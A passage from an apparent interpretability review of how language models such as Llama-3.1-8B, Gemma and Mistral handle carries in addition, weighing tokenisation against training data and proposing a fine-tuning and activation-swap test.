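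| A carry resolved through a long cascade | Supported by swaps in two-layer networks | Not yet isolated |
| An estimate of the whole total | Known only from a hand-set network | Proposed for Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in a related form for Qwen3-4B |

Tokenisation probably accounts for some of these differences. Llama-3.1-8B receives each number in short sums as one token, as does the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, and both models represent numbers on circles. But Mistral and Gemma receive separate digits and still have trouble with cascades, so tokenisation can't be the whole explanation.

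The training data may matter more. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the data of large pretrained models "never forced a systematic carry". Looking one column ahead is enough for most sums, and arithmetic is only a small part of what these models learn. Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks on almost nothing but arithmetic and added many extra sums with cascades. Familiarity with the usual digit order may also matter. Olmo-3-7B got fewer sums right when Dalton asked for the units digit first, the order that best suits the school method, although Dalton tested the two formats on different sums.

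One could test the training-data explanation by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on sums with many cascades, then repeating the tens swap with a source whose tens digits sum to 9 and whose units digits carry. If the model has learned to resolve cascades, copying the activations that hold the resolved carry should now raise the hundreds digit by one. *The Lookahead Limitation* also proposes training on tasks that require a longer lookahead, but doesn't try it.
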